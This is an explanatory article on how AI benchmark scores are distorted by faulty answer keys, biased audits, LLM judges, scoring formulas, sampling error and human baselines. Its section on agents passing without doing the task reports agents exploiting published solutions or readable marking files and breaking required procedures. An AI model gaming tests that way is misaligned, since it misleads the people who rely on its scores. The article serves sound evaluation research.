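A perfect solver has p = 1. If it never matches a faulty key, m = 0 and its score is 1 − e. With one key in ten wrong, it would score 90%, and the missing ten points would reflect errors in the keys rather than a limit of its ability.

With 42% in this formula, the first version of FrontierMath would have had a ceiling of 58% if m were zero. But a fault in a question doesn't always stop a model from matching the key. The FrontierMath contributor heard how models had approached a problem with faulty wording, and concluded that they had basically understood from context what the contributor meant to write. Models don't always recover the author's intention, though. Epoch AI found that several had correctly answered a public problem as it was mistakenly written, rather than as its author intended.

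Epoch AI's count from October 2025 offers a rough check. Tiers 1–3 then had 290 private problems, and at least one model had matched the answer key on 165 of them across all of Epoch AI's runs. If 43% of the keys had been impossible to match, models could have matched the key on only about 166 problems, and they would already have done so on nearly all of them. That would be very surprising, given that the best single run scored 29%. Some of the 165 were probably problems that Epoch AI later changed.

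CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and other condensed matter, is a clearer case. Ansari and colleagues' auditors checked every question, repaired 29 and removed one, so 60% were faulty. If no model could match a faulty key, the highest possible score before the repairs would have been 40%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 61%. Even if it answered all 20 sound questions correctly every time, it must have matched the key on at least 35% of its attempts at the faulty ones.

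FrontierMath needed changes to 42% of its problems. A perfect solver would have scored between 58% and 100% on the old version, depending on how many of the faulty answer keys it matched.

A high score also limits how many answer keys can be impossible for a solver to match. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems that remain in version 2, so at most one of those keys can be impossible to match. This doesn't prove that the other 40 are correct, because OpenAI has access to part of the benchmark and a model could in principle have learned a wrong key.

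The October 2025 article also shows how underestimating the error rate can affect a forecast. Epoch AI guessed that repeated attempts by all existing models would solve at most 70% of the problems. It allowed 10% for errors and concluded that about 20% were likely out of reach. It had also run GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, without success. A problem that is too hard would give that result, but so would a wrong answer key. Since 43% of the problems in those tiers needed changes, some that looked out of reach may have been flawed rather than too hard.

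### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited Humanity's Last Exam after finding some of its questions puzzling. In 2025 it reported that the answers to about 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the audit combined human review with AI analysis, and that the exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

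FutureHouse blamed the organisers' practice of rewarding contributors for questions that models failed. Filtering for such questions concentrates errors even when contributors are careful. Suppose they submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and leading models can solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter discards 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 with wrong keys, provided no model happens to give the wrong answer in the key. Of the 240 surviving questions, 50 are faulty, or 21%, although only 5% of the submissions were. If the models could solve 95% of the sound questions, about half of the survivors would be faulty. The share of faulty questions therefore rises as models improve, unless later reviewers catch the errors.

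Phan and colleagues did their own check of questions in these subjects and reported, in a revised version of their paper, that experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of them. The rate rose to 25% when they counted disagreements in a way closer to FutureHouse's, so much of the dispute is about what counts as an error. A published paper that contradicts a key is a good reason to examine the key, but the paper may be wrong. Expert reviewers can also disagree about a question that has a definite answer.

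If these error rates held for the whole exam and no model could match a faulty key, a perfect solver would score 82% using the organisers' rate and 71% using FutureHouse's. GPT-6 Astra's score of 57.2% would then mean it answered about 70% or 81% of the sound questions correctly, respectively. Both error rates come from chemistry and biology questions, and the rates in other subjects may be higher or lower.

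The physics questions appear to be worse. Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 202 text-only physics questions from the exam and had experts examine the 98 that it failed on every attempt. The experts found that the question or answer key was faulty in 86 cases, the grading was wrong in four, and the model was wrong in eight. Removing the 86 faulty questions raised the model's average score over four attempts from 47.3% to 78.7%.

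The score rose entirely because the test got shorter. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 96 correct answers, and 78.7% on the remaining 116 equals about 91. The higher score is fair only if the experts were right about the deleted questions. On CMT-Benchmark, the auditors repaired questions instead of deleting them, and the same model went from the equivalent of about 31 correct answers to about 43. That gain came from questions whose wording or answer keys the experts had fixed.

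The 86 deleted questions make up 43% of the original 202, almost the same share as in FrontierMath, but here the ceiling formula is nearly accurate for GPT-5.6-Sol. The auditors looked only at questions the model had failed, so its answers rarely matched the faulty keys. A perfect solver that matched the same faulty keys would have scored only a little over 57%.

Several cleaned versions of the exam now exist. FutureHouse released a vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. Ansari and colleagues have a set of 116 physics questions, and they also cite HLE-Verified (2026), whose makers report substantially higher scores after expert correction. Anyone comparing two scores on "Humanity's Last Exam" needs to check that both used the same questions.

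### When errors change the ranking

Errors in the answer key don't change how models rank if every model matches the faulty keys equally often. The faulty keys then add the same amount to every model's score, and the gap between any two models shrinks to 1 − e times its true size, where e is the share of faulty keys. With 42% of keys faulty, a true lead of 10 points would appear as 5.8 points.

The ranking of models can change when they differ in m, the share of faulty keys they match. Suppose 42% of keys are faulty. Model A answers 80% of the sound items correctly and never matches a faulty key, so it scores 46.4%. Model B answers 75% of the sound items correctly and matches one faulty key in ten, so it scores 47.7% and ranks above A despite being less accurate on the sound items.

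A model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. If the key to a chemistry question relies on a popular misconception, a model gets credit for repeating the misconception but not for answering correctly. Question writers who use AI to work out their answers can also introduce errors that a related model may repeat. Some of the physicists who wrote problems for Chandra and colleagues had used AI tools in solving them.

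Ansari and colleagues' results include examples of changed and unchanged rankings. The figures below are average scores over four attempts, in per cent.

| Model | Exam physics, before | Exam physics, after | CMT-Benchmark, before | CMT-Benchmark, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3 | 78.7 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0 | 75.7 | 53.5 | 85.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0 | 72.8 | 61.5 | 84.2 |
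| Gemini 3.1 Pro (no tools) | 41.0 | 64.9 | 50.5 | 78.1 |

CMT-Benchmark gives the cleaner comparison because the repairs changed only the questions and answer keys, not the marking procedure. Kimi K3 led Claude Fable 5 by eight points before the repairs and trailed it by one point afterwards. Kimi K3's original half-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol meant little, since it amounted to one answer in 200.

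On the exam's physics questions, the order of the top three models hardly changed after the audit, but the gap between the highest and lowest of their scores grew from 0.3 points to almost six. If all three had matched the faulty keys equally often, a true gap of six points would have appeared as more than three in the original scores. Chance, or the way the researchers chose which questions to audit, may explain part of why the original gap was so much smaller.

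### Does auditing only the failures bias the result?

The questions that the best model fails are likely to include some with wrong answer keys, but starting an audit with them can favour that model.

Auditing only the items that one model failed can favor that model in a comparison. In a hypothetical test of 100 items, 20 are faulty. Models A and B each answer 60 of the 80 sound items correctly, and each matches the key on five faulty items, with no overlap between the two sets. Both score 65%. Auditors examine only the items that A failed and delete the 15 faulty ones they find. This removes the five faulty items that B matched but keeps the five that A matched. Model A now scores 65 out of 85, or 76.5%, and model B scores 60 out of 85, or 70.6%. Deleting all 20 faulty items would have given both models 75%.

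Ansari and colleagues chose which of the exam's physics questions to audit based on GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, and after the corrections that model's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3 points. On CMT-Benchmark, where the auditors checked every question, its lead shrank from 7.5 points to 2. We would expect this pattern if the objection were right, but two benchmarks are too few to settle the matter. Selection can't explain away the main finding, because CMT-Benchmark scores also rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that some of their scores before and after correction come from different sets of questions. They also point out that the model had often answered the deleted questions correctly but was marked wrong because the answer key was wrong.

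TheoPhysEval has a milder form of the same problem. Experts wrote its 50 unpublished problems by drawing on their research notes or changing the details of calculations in recent papers. A typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less. The organisers wanted the set to represent theoretical physics problems, so they didn't reject a problem merely because AI could solve it. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to fail several problems, but consulting the experts revealed subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

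After the final runs, the organisers also used an automated analysis, which found two questions that hadn't fully specified their conventions. They widened the answer key to accept the choices that models had made. The one problem that no model solved asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution involves some play on the wording. The organisers kept it because researchers do encounter slightly imprecise data.

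These corrections are convincing evidence that a strong model can find errors a specialist missed, but weaker evidence that every remaining key is right. Someone rechecked a key when Astra's answer differed from it. If a contributor's AI tool and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check.

Auditing a random sample removes the selection problem. The auditors choose items without regard to how any model answered, and solve each one without seeing the key or a model's response. If 42 out of 100 are faulty, the share in the whole test is probably between 32% and 52%. The FrontierMath organisers sampled at random in 2024, so their low estimate suggests that how thoroughly auditors review the items matters as much as how they choose them. For a small test, checking every item is better because it also produces a corrected test.

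### Can AI audit its own test?

Using AI to find errors in an answer key may be circular. If testers replaced the key with a model's answer whenever the two disagreed, that model would score 100% on any test. Using a model from another company helps less than it might seem to, because models from different companies may make similar mistakes. Of the 165 FrontierMath problems that models had solved by October 2025, 140 had been solved in at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch AI compared. Epoch AI concluded that models from different developers have fairly similar skills.

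The main safeguard is to have AI flag possible faults and people decide which are real. In an audit of Terminal-Bench 2, Gabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each task, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. The model rated 15 tasks at 3 or below. Gabor checked these by hand, rejected two as false alarms and lacked the expertise to judge three, which left ten. In one false alarm, the model had flagged the tests for a chess task as missing certain cases that they covered.

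The benchmark's makers had already spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had used an AI agent to look for ways to cheat. AI auditing was still worthwhile because it was cheap enough to run on every task, including those that looked fine.

Human judgement answers the charge of circularity well when people can confirm the fault themselves. If a model points out that a formula gives a negative length, it doesn't matter that a model noticed it. Human judgement is a weaker answer when the argument is many pages long and the reviewer sees the model's reasoning first, because a fluent but mistaken argument can persuade even an expert. The risk is lower if the reviewer solves the problem before reading either argument.

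Gabor recommends that benchmark makers fix errors in small numbered releases, as software developers do, and rerun models only on the tasks that changed. A benchmark maintainer replied in the comments that this is harder than it sounds, because companies withdraw old models, AI agent tests are slow and difficult to run, and a test that keeps changing loses much of its value for comparing results over time.

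The work needed to update old results for a new version depends on what was corrected. If an item was deleted, testers can drop it from the old results, and if only the key was wrong, they can re-mark the saved answers. If the question itself changed, they have to run the models again. That is impossible for a model that is no longer available, so its old score can't be compared with scores on the new version. For example, a model that answers 85% of sound problems correctly and never matches a faulty key would score about 49% on a version with 42% of its keys faulty and 85% on a fully corrected one, without having improved.

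## Scoring: how answers become a number

Even if a benchmark's questions are sound and its answer key is correct, markers can still reject a correct response or accept a wrong one. The test-makers then combine the marks into a single number, and how they do so can change the result as much as the answers do.

### Exact answers and checking programs

The simplest method compares the response with the key, character by character. This works for coloured grids but is often too strict for other answers, such as fractions that could also be written as decimals. A looser rule may accept wrong answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a check that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. The check is reliable because it gives the same result every time, but it is invalid because it would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

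If a model can't produce a full set of outputs, ARC Prize counts the remaining tasks as incorrect, according to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A low score may therefore include technical failures as well as wrong answers.

When many responses could be right, test-makers often write a program that checks whether a response works. SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, runs tests on the repaired code. A faulty repair can pass if the tests cover only a few cases, and a good one can fail if they require a detail that wasn't in the task, such as the exact wording of an error message. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites an automated audit by Tu and colleagues that found tests rejecting correct solutions.

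Programs can also check answers to problems that nobody has solved, if the solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. HorizonMath, for example, accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a reference number to high precision. A match is strong evidence that the formula is correct but not proof, because two different numbers can agree to many digits. For instance, e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number but is not one. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has a separate checking program for each of its 50 problems. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs might miss correct solutions. It also estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so no model could score 100%.

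### Language models as judges

Language models are popular judges for open questions because they can compare answers that are worded differently. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a judge is wrong, using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician reviewed the whole set twice, edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for automatic marking, mostly because they asked for a proof or an estimate or included an image. That left 4,181 problems with exact answers.

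Two judges marked five leading models' answers to these problems: Omni-Judge, an inexpensive model that Omni-MATH's creators had trained to mark answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of those disagreements. In 14 cases, the problem or its answer key was at fault. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining sampled disagreements.

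The 96.4% is a share of the disputed answers only. The judges disagreed on about 8% of GPT-5's answers, so if the sample was typical, Omni-Judge misjudged roughly 7% of all GPT-5's answers. This estimate excludes any answers on which both judges made the same mistake, which the study didn't count.

In most of its errors, Omni-Judge misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one problem, the answer key gave the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are always equal (for n = 3, both are 4), but Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because the expressions looked different.

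These errors didn't affect all models equally. GPT-5's overall score was almost the same with either judge, so Omni-Judge must have accepted many wrong answers as well as rejected right ones. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking 3.9 points higher. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place overall.

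Judge errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a model answers a share p of the items correctly, and the judge rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones. The measured score is

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

Suppose a judge marks 5% of correct answers as wrong and 5% of wrong answers as correct. A model that is right half the time scores 50%, because the two kinds of error cancel out, and only 5% of the answers marked wrong are really correct. A model that is right 98% of the time scores 93.2%. Of every 1,000 answers it gives, the judge marks 68 as wrong, but 49 of those are correct, so most of the model's apparent failures are the judge's errors.

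The example keeps the judge's error rates fixed, but they may rise as problems get harder. Ballon and colleagues found that the judges disagreed more often on harder problems. Harder problems tend to have more complicated answers, which a judge weaker than the model may not follow.

A better judge doesn't prevent every scoring error. For 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with an image, GPT-5 answered that a necessary figure or other information was missing. It was right each time, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses as incorrect and Omni-Judge marked 27 as incorrect. On another problem, GPT-5 gave an estimate that would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's rules, but it received no credit. The judges had been told to compare the final answer with the key, and a good estimate or a justified refusal doesn't match it. Ballon and colleagues recommend allowing partial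 credit and abstentions, and using several judges for disputed answers.

The test covered only two judges, each with one set of instructions, so Omni-Judge's error rate is weak evidence of how newer judges perform. But instructions can cause grading errors however capable the judge is. GPT-5 mini once rejected an answer that was more complete than the key because it was instructed to treat the key as correct.

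When a task has no single reference answer, the judge scores responses against a list of criteria called a rubric. Even a consistent judge will score inaccurately if the rubric omits something essential. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, had two people review the rubrics for a sample of 180 tasks. They checked whether each rubric matched the intended ability, covered the main conditions for success and relied only on evidence the judge could see.

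### Human graders and formal proof

People can assess work that is hard to score with an answer key or rubric. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025), for example, gives AI agents paid freelance projects and has people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's.

The First Proof project uses expert referees to grade mathematical proofs. In its second round, four AI systems attempted ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who had written them. They could ask for minor or major revisions, as journal referees can, and they considered novelty and clarity as well as correctness. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that refereeing gives more nuanced verdicts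 than pass or fail, but that the judgements are subjective and referees must repeat the work for every new system.

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, released by Epoch AI, uses formal proofs in Lean instead. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The benchmark has 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

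The model works in one isolated environment and the checker runs in another. The checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture using only Lean's standard axioms. This leaves little room for a wrong proof to pass. The main remaining risk is that the Lean statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant. Fifty of the statements came from an existing public library. An automated process produced the other 18, and Bloom checked each one.

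A benchmark that requires formal proofs is more likely to reject correct mathematics than to accept incorrect mathematics. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money before translating it into Lean, especially if the argument uses standard results that Lean's library lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may therefore substantially understate mathematical ability.

In the first results, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and four other models resolved none. Astra also produced a third valid solution, which disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The testers didn't count it because it cost $405, and the benchmark measures what a model can do for $300. Astra had been able to exceed that limit because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices, so the testers metered its spending at an older model's rates, which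 were about half as high.

The 3% also comes from an early run and does not show how many of the problems are now solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by someone by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

### Scoring actions in ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no answer to mark, so the score compares the number of actions on each level with a human baseline, now the median for first-time players who finished that level. Reasoning steps and tool calls don't count as actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for a completed level:

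level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model scores 100% for finishing in 20 actions, 64% for 25 actions, and 25% for 40 actions. For a model that finishes in 15 actions, the squared ratio is 178%, which the cap reduces to 115%.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores. The first level has a weight of one, the second a weight of two, and so on, because the early levels are meant to be easy. A model can't score more on a game than the weighted share of levels it finished. If it finishes the first four of five levels, its maximum is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

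ARC Prize changed the scoring rules on 14 April 2026, three weeks after the launch. Before that, the baseline was the second-best human on each level, and the cap was 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lucky early choice could decide who set the old baseline. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still couldn't score 100%. As of late November, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) listed no further scoring changes.

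The foundation put the effect of both changes at about half a percentage point. Leading models were scoring close to zero at the time, and the effect can be much larger for a model near human level. If the second-best person took 16 actions on the level described above, the model that took 25 actions would have scored 41% under the old rules instead of 64%.

ARC Prize's documents are also inconsistent about the cap. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which allows a level score of up to 1.32, while the text of the same paper and the online documentation give 1.15 as the maximum. A model that reaches the cap on the first five levels of a six-level game and takes twice the baseline on the last would score 89% with the lower cap and 100% with the higher one.

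The foundation squares the ratio because a plain ratio would give half credit to a model that took twice as many actions as a person. As a result, the total is hard to interpret by itself. Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness, could have finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or matched the baseline on some levels and failed the rest. ARC Prize reports that once leading models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do, which makes the second explanation more likely.

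momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on a discussion forum, objected that the metric punishes any result below human level and can't measure results above it. The first complaint is partly right: a model that takes 25% more actions than the baseline loses 36% of the credit, which is steep but not all-or-nothing. The second is stronger. In one run, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline. Its score for that run was 98.6%, and it couldn't have gone above 100% however few actions it took.

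To limit costs, the testers also stop a model when it has used five times the human median on a level. Without this cut-off, a model that finished a level at six times the median would earn 2.8% for it. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible, which is true for a model scoring 60%. But the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch, so finishing a few more levels slowly could have raised their scores by a large proportion.

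### Passing without doing the task

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Programs that mark agents' work often check only what the agent leaves behind, such as a changed file or database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find cases where such marking goes wrong. The checklist covers whether the task is a fair test of the intended ability, whether the marking correctly shows whether the task was solved, and whether the benchmark's makers disclose its weaknesses.

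Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found several new faults. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent could score up to 38% by doing nothing, and could also gain credit by listing every possible answer. WebArena, which uses realistic websites, overestimated performance by 1.4–5.2% because it relied on loose text matching and a language-model judge that nobody had validated. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, didn't fully separate the agent from the material used to mark it. Zhu and colleagues report that such faults can make performance estimates wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

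Sometimes the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the company's rules forbid. A good agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, so a program that checks only the database passes both. The remedy is to add a condition, such as requiring the agent to tell the customer about the rule.

A do-nothing agent is a useful check because it takes almost no effort to run, and any score above zero identifies tasks that need a closer look. Subtracting its score from the other scores doesn't adequately correct them. Suppose 38 tasks out of 100 can be passed by doing nothing, and a model passes 60. Between 22 and 60 of its passes could have come from the other 62 tasks, so it may have solved anywhere from 35% to 97% of them. The testers have to look at the results task by task or, better, correct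 the marking and run the test again.

Random play is another useful baseline. Before accepting a game for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's developers had programs press buttons at random and required that they beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Opening levels were exempt because they serve as tutorials. Random play beats the first level of one public game once in 355 tries.

UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the project's public repository, includes a correction for the do-nothing fault in τ-bench, so the 38% applies only to the older version of that benchmark. It also includes a correction for a fault affecting 13 of the 46 tasks in one part of OSWorld. Not every benchmark had marking faults. The lab gave full marks for this part of the checklist to three benchmarks, including CyBench, a test of computer security skills, but only 50% to τ-bench and SWE-Lancer.

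Later audits looked at what agents had actually done. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. For each one, they looked for an opening, such as a published solution or a readable marking file, then asked how the agent had used it and whether the resulting score was misleading. Their measure of inflation is

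G = S_exploit − S_intended

which is the score obtained with the shortcut minus the score for solving the tasks as intended. If an agent scores 60% with a shortcut and 45% without it, G is 15 points. They found evidence of openings and of agents gaming the test in 67.0% of the records from one benchmark, Frontier Science, and in 66.7% of the tasks in another, AutoLab. Neither figure is an average for all 15 benchmarks, and neither is a measure of how far the scores were inflated.

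An agent can also reach the right result by a forbidden method. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which agents broke the required procedure in 27% to 78% of their reported successes. Whether these should count as successes depends on the claim being made. They may show that the agent can do the task, but a company that needs its refund rules followed would call them failures.

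A benchmark can pass one audit and still have some of these faults, because each kind of audit can miss faults that another would find. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that some audits examine the instructions and marking programs, some check the verdicts, and others compare what an agent reported with what it did.

### Chance and the number of items

Even perfect marking leaves some uncertainty, because a test contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on unlimited items of the same kind. If each item is simply right or wrong, and the items are independent, it is

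SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of items. For a model that gets 50% on 120 items, this is √(0.5 × 0.5/120) = 0.046, or about 4.6 percentage points. The true rate will be within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, so a score of 50% is compatible with anything from about 41% to 59%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. At the same pass rate, it would be about 7.6 points on the 43 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier and one point on the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

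Each ARC-AGI-3 game is scored from 0% to 100% rather than pass or fail, so the standard error formula for pass-or-fail results gives an upper limit. For Astra's 62.7% on the 55 semi-private games, that limit is 6.5 points.

The formula gives a standard error of zero when a model gets everything wrong or everything right, which understates the uncertainty. Four models resolved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, but this doesn't prove that they never could. A model with a true success rate of 2 in 68, the rate measured for Astra, would still resolve none about 13% of the time.

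When items are related, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Seven of the Erdős problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom think a single new insight could solve all seven, though they would be surprised if it did. The seven problems would then count more like one item than seven.

### One run or several

Variation between items and variation between runs need different remedies. Imagine two models that each average 50% on 120 items. The first answers the same 60 items correctly every time and fails the rest. It scores 50% on every run, but might do better or worse on a new set of questions. The second has an even chance of answering each item correctly. Its expected score would still be 50% on new questions of the same kind, but its actual score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4.6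 points.

If p_i is a model's chance of answering item i correctly, and the testers average k runs, then

SE² = Var(p_i)/n + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)/(nk)

The first term is the variation between items, and the second is the variation between runs. Repeated runs reduce only the second, so they can't make up for having too few items. Averaging four runs cuts the second model's standard error from 4.6 points to 2.3 but leaves the first model's at 4.6.

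ARC Prize's single-run rule is a reasonable way to save money, since four runs of Astra at its highest setting with the standard harness would have cost over $100,000. The ordinary standard error for one run includes both variation between tasks and variation between runs, but one run can't separate the two, which makes odd results hard to explain. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning setting at "none" and 17.5% at "low". If the two runs are treated as independent, the gap is more than twice its standard error, so it may be real. Repeating both runs would be the obvious way to check.

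The extra attempts on the Erdős problems show how much results can vary between runs. Adamczewski and Bloom's team had Astra retry many of the conjectures outside the official test, with varying budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra resolved one conjecture in six of six attempts, another in four of four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three each. A single run would probably have missed at least one of the last three. One success is enough for a mathematician who wants a proof, because the checker discards the failures.

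Consistency matters much more when nobody checks the answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests consistency with 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Google DeepMind and other Google researchers published the benchmark in November. Its questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers compare how often a model succeeds at least once in four attempts with how often it succeeds on every attempt and across the variants.

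Two models with the same ordinary pass rate, the average score on a single attempt, can differ in how consistently they answer each question. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly will get all four attempts right on about 88.5% of questions (0.97⁴), while a model that always answers 97% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest will get all four right on 97% of them.

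Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt. They solved every family on the lenient measure, which required only one success in four, and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. The gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text and symbols.

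The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. That selection makes the exam good at exposing inconsistency, but it also means these figures don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The failure rate on everyday questions is probably lower.

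## Human baselines: what "human level" is compared with

An AI's score of 60% could be far above or far below what people score on the same test. Reports of AI results therefore often include a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same items. "Human level" can refer to at least four baselines: the average, median, or best score among the participants, or the score of a panel, which gets credit for every task that any member solved.

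Suppose five people try the same ten puzzles.

| Participant | Puzzles solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 80% |
| Ben | 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 | 50% |
| Chloe | 4, 5, 9, 10 | 40% |
| Dev | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 40% |
| Eva | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |

The average score is 50%, the median is 40% and the best is 80%. The panel scores 100%, although nobody solved all ten puzzles. If a model scored 60%, it would be true to report either that it beat the average person or that it was 40 points behind humans.

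The best score and the panel score also depend on how many people take part. Adding a sixth participant could raise either score but could never lower it, so a large enough panel will solve almost anything that people can solve.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the score of 100%

Two people tried the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize's leaderboard gave human scores of 98% for that benchmark and 100% for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, points out that these are different kinds of baseline. The 98% was one person's score, while the 100% means that at least two people solved each task, so the higher figure doesn't show that ARC-AGI-2 is easier for people.

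The human study for *ARC-AGI-2* had 407 participants, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. They received $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. About nine or ten people tried each task. The foundation kept a task only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. For tasks with several test grids, solving one grid was enough.

In the final benchmark, an average of 75% of the people who tried a test grid solved it, and the average participant solved 66% of the tasks they tried. The forum post argues that the easier public training tasks raise the 75% average. It estimates from one of the paper's charts that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task, which would put average human performance on those tasks at 53% or lower. By that estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as the average participant when it scored 52.9%, even though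 that score is only about half of the leaderboard's 100%.

The rule of two solvers is also fairly lenient. If 20% of people can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is a 62% chance that at least two will succeed. Even a puzzle that only 10% can solve has a 26% chance of being kept. Selection also inflates the human average if it is calculated from the same answers. Among puzzles that 20% of people can solve, the ones that pass would show an average success rate of 28%. Testing the surviving puzzles on new people would remove this bias.

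### How people did on ARC-AGI-3

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation ran similar sessions several times a week at a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's article on the study gives 458 participants. Participants earned $115–140 per session plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, and were prompted to finish after 20 minutes and stopped at 30. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

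ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", but in its results for the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 plays (42%) reached the end. All ten people who played one game finished it, while only two of the 14 who played another did.

The human baseline for scoring AI leaves out the people who failed. For each level, the foundation ranks those who completed it by how few actions they used and takes the middle person, or the one who used more actions if two people are in the middle. momom2 objects that this gives humans a score of 100% by definition, whatever share of them finish.

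In the public results for the six-level game ft09, four of ten players completed every level, and the others completed three, two, two, one, zero and zero. The scoring rules give later levels more weight and unfinished levels no credit, so those ten people could have averaged at most 46%, however efficiently they played. A model with that score would match or beat the average participant, but the leaderboard would show it at less than half of human performance.

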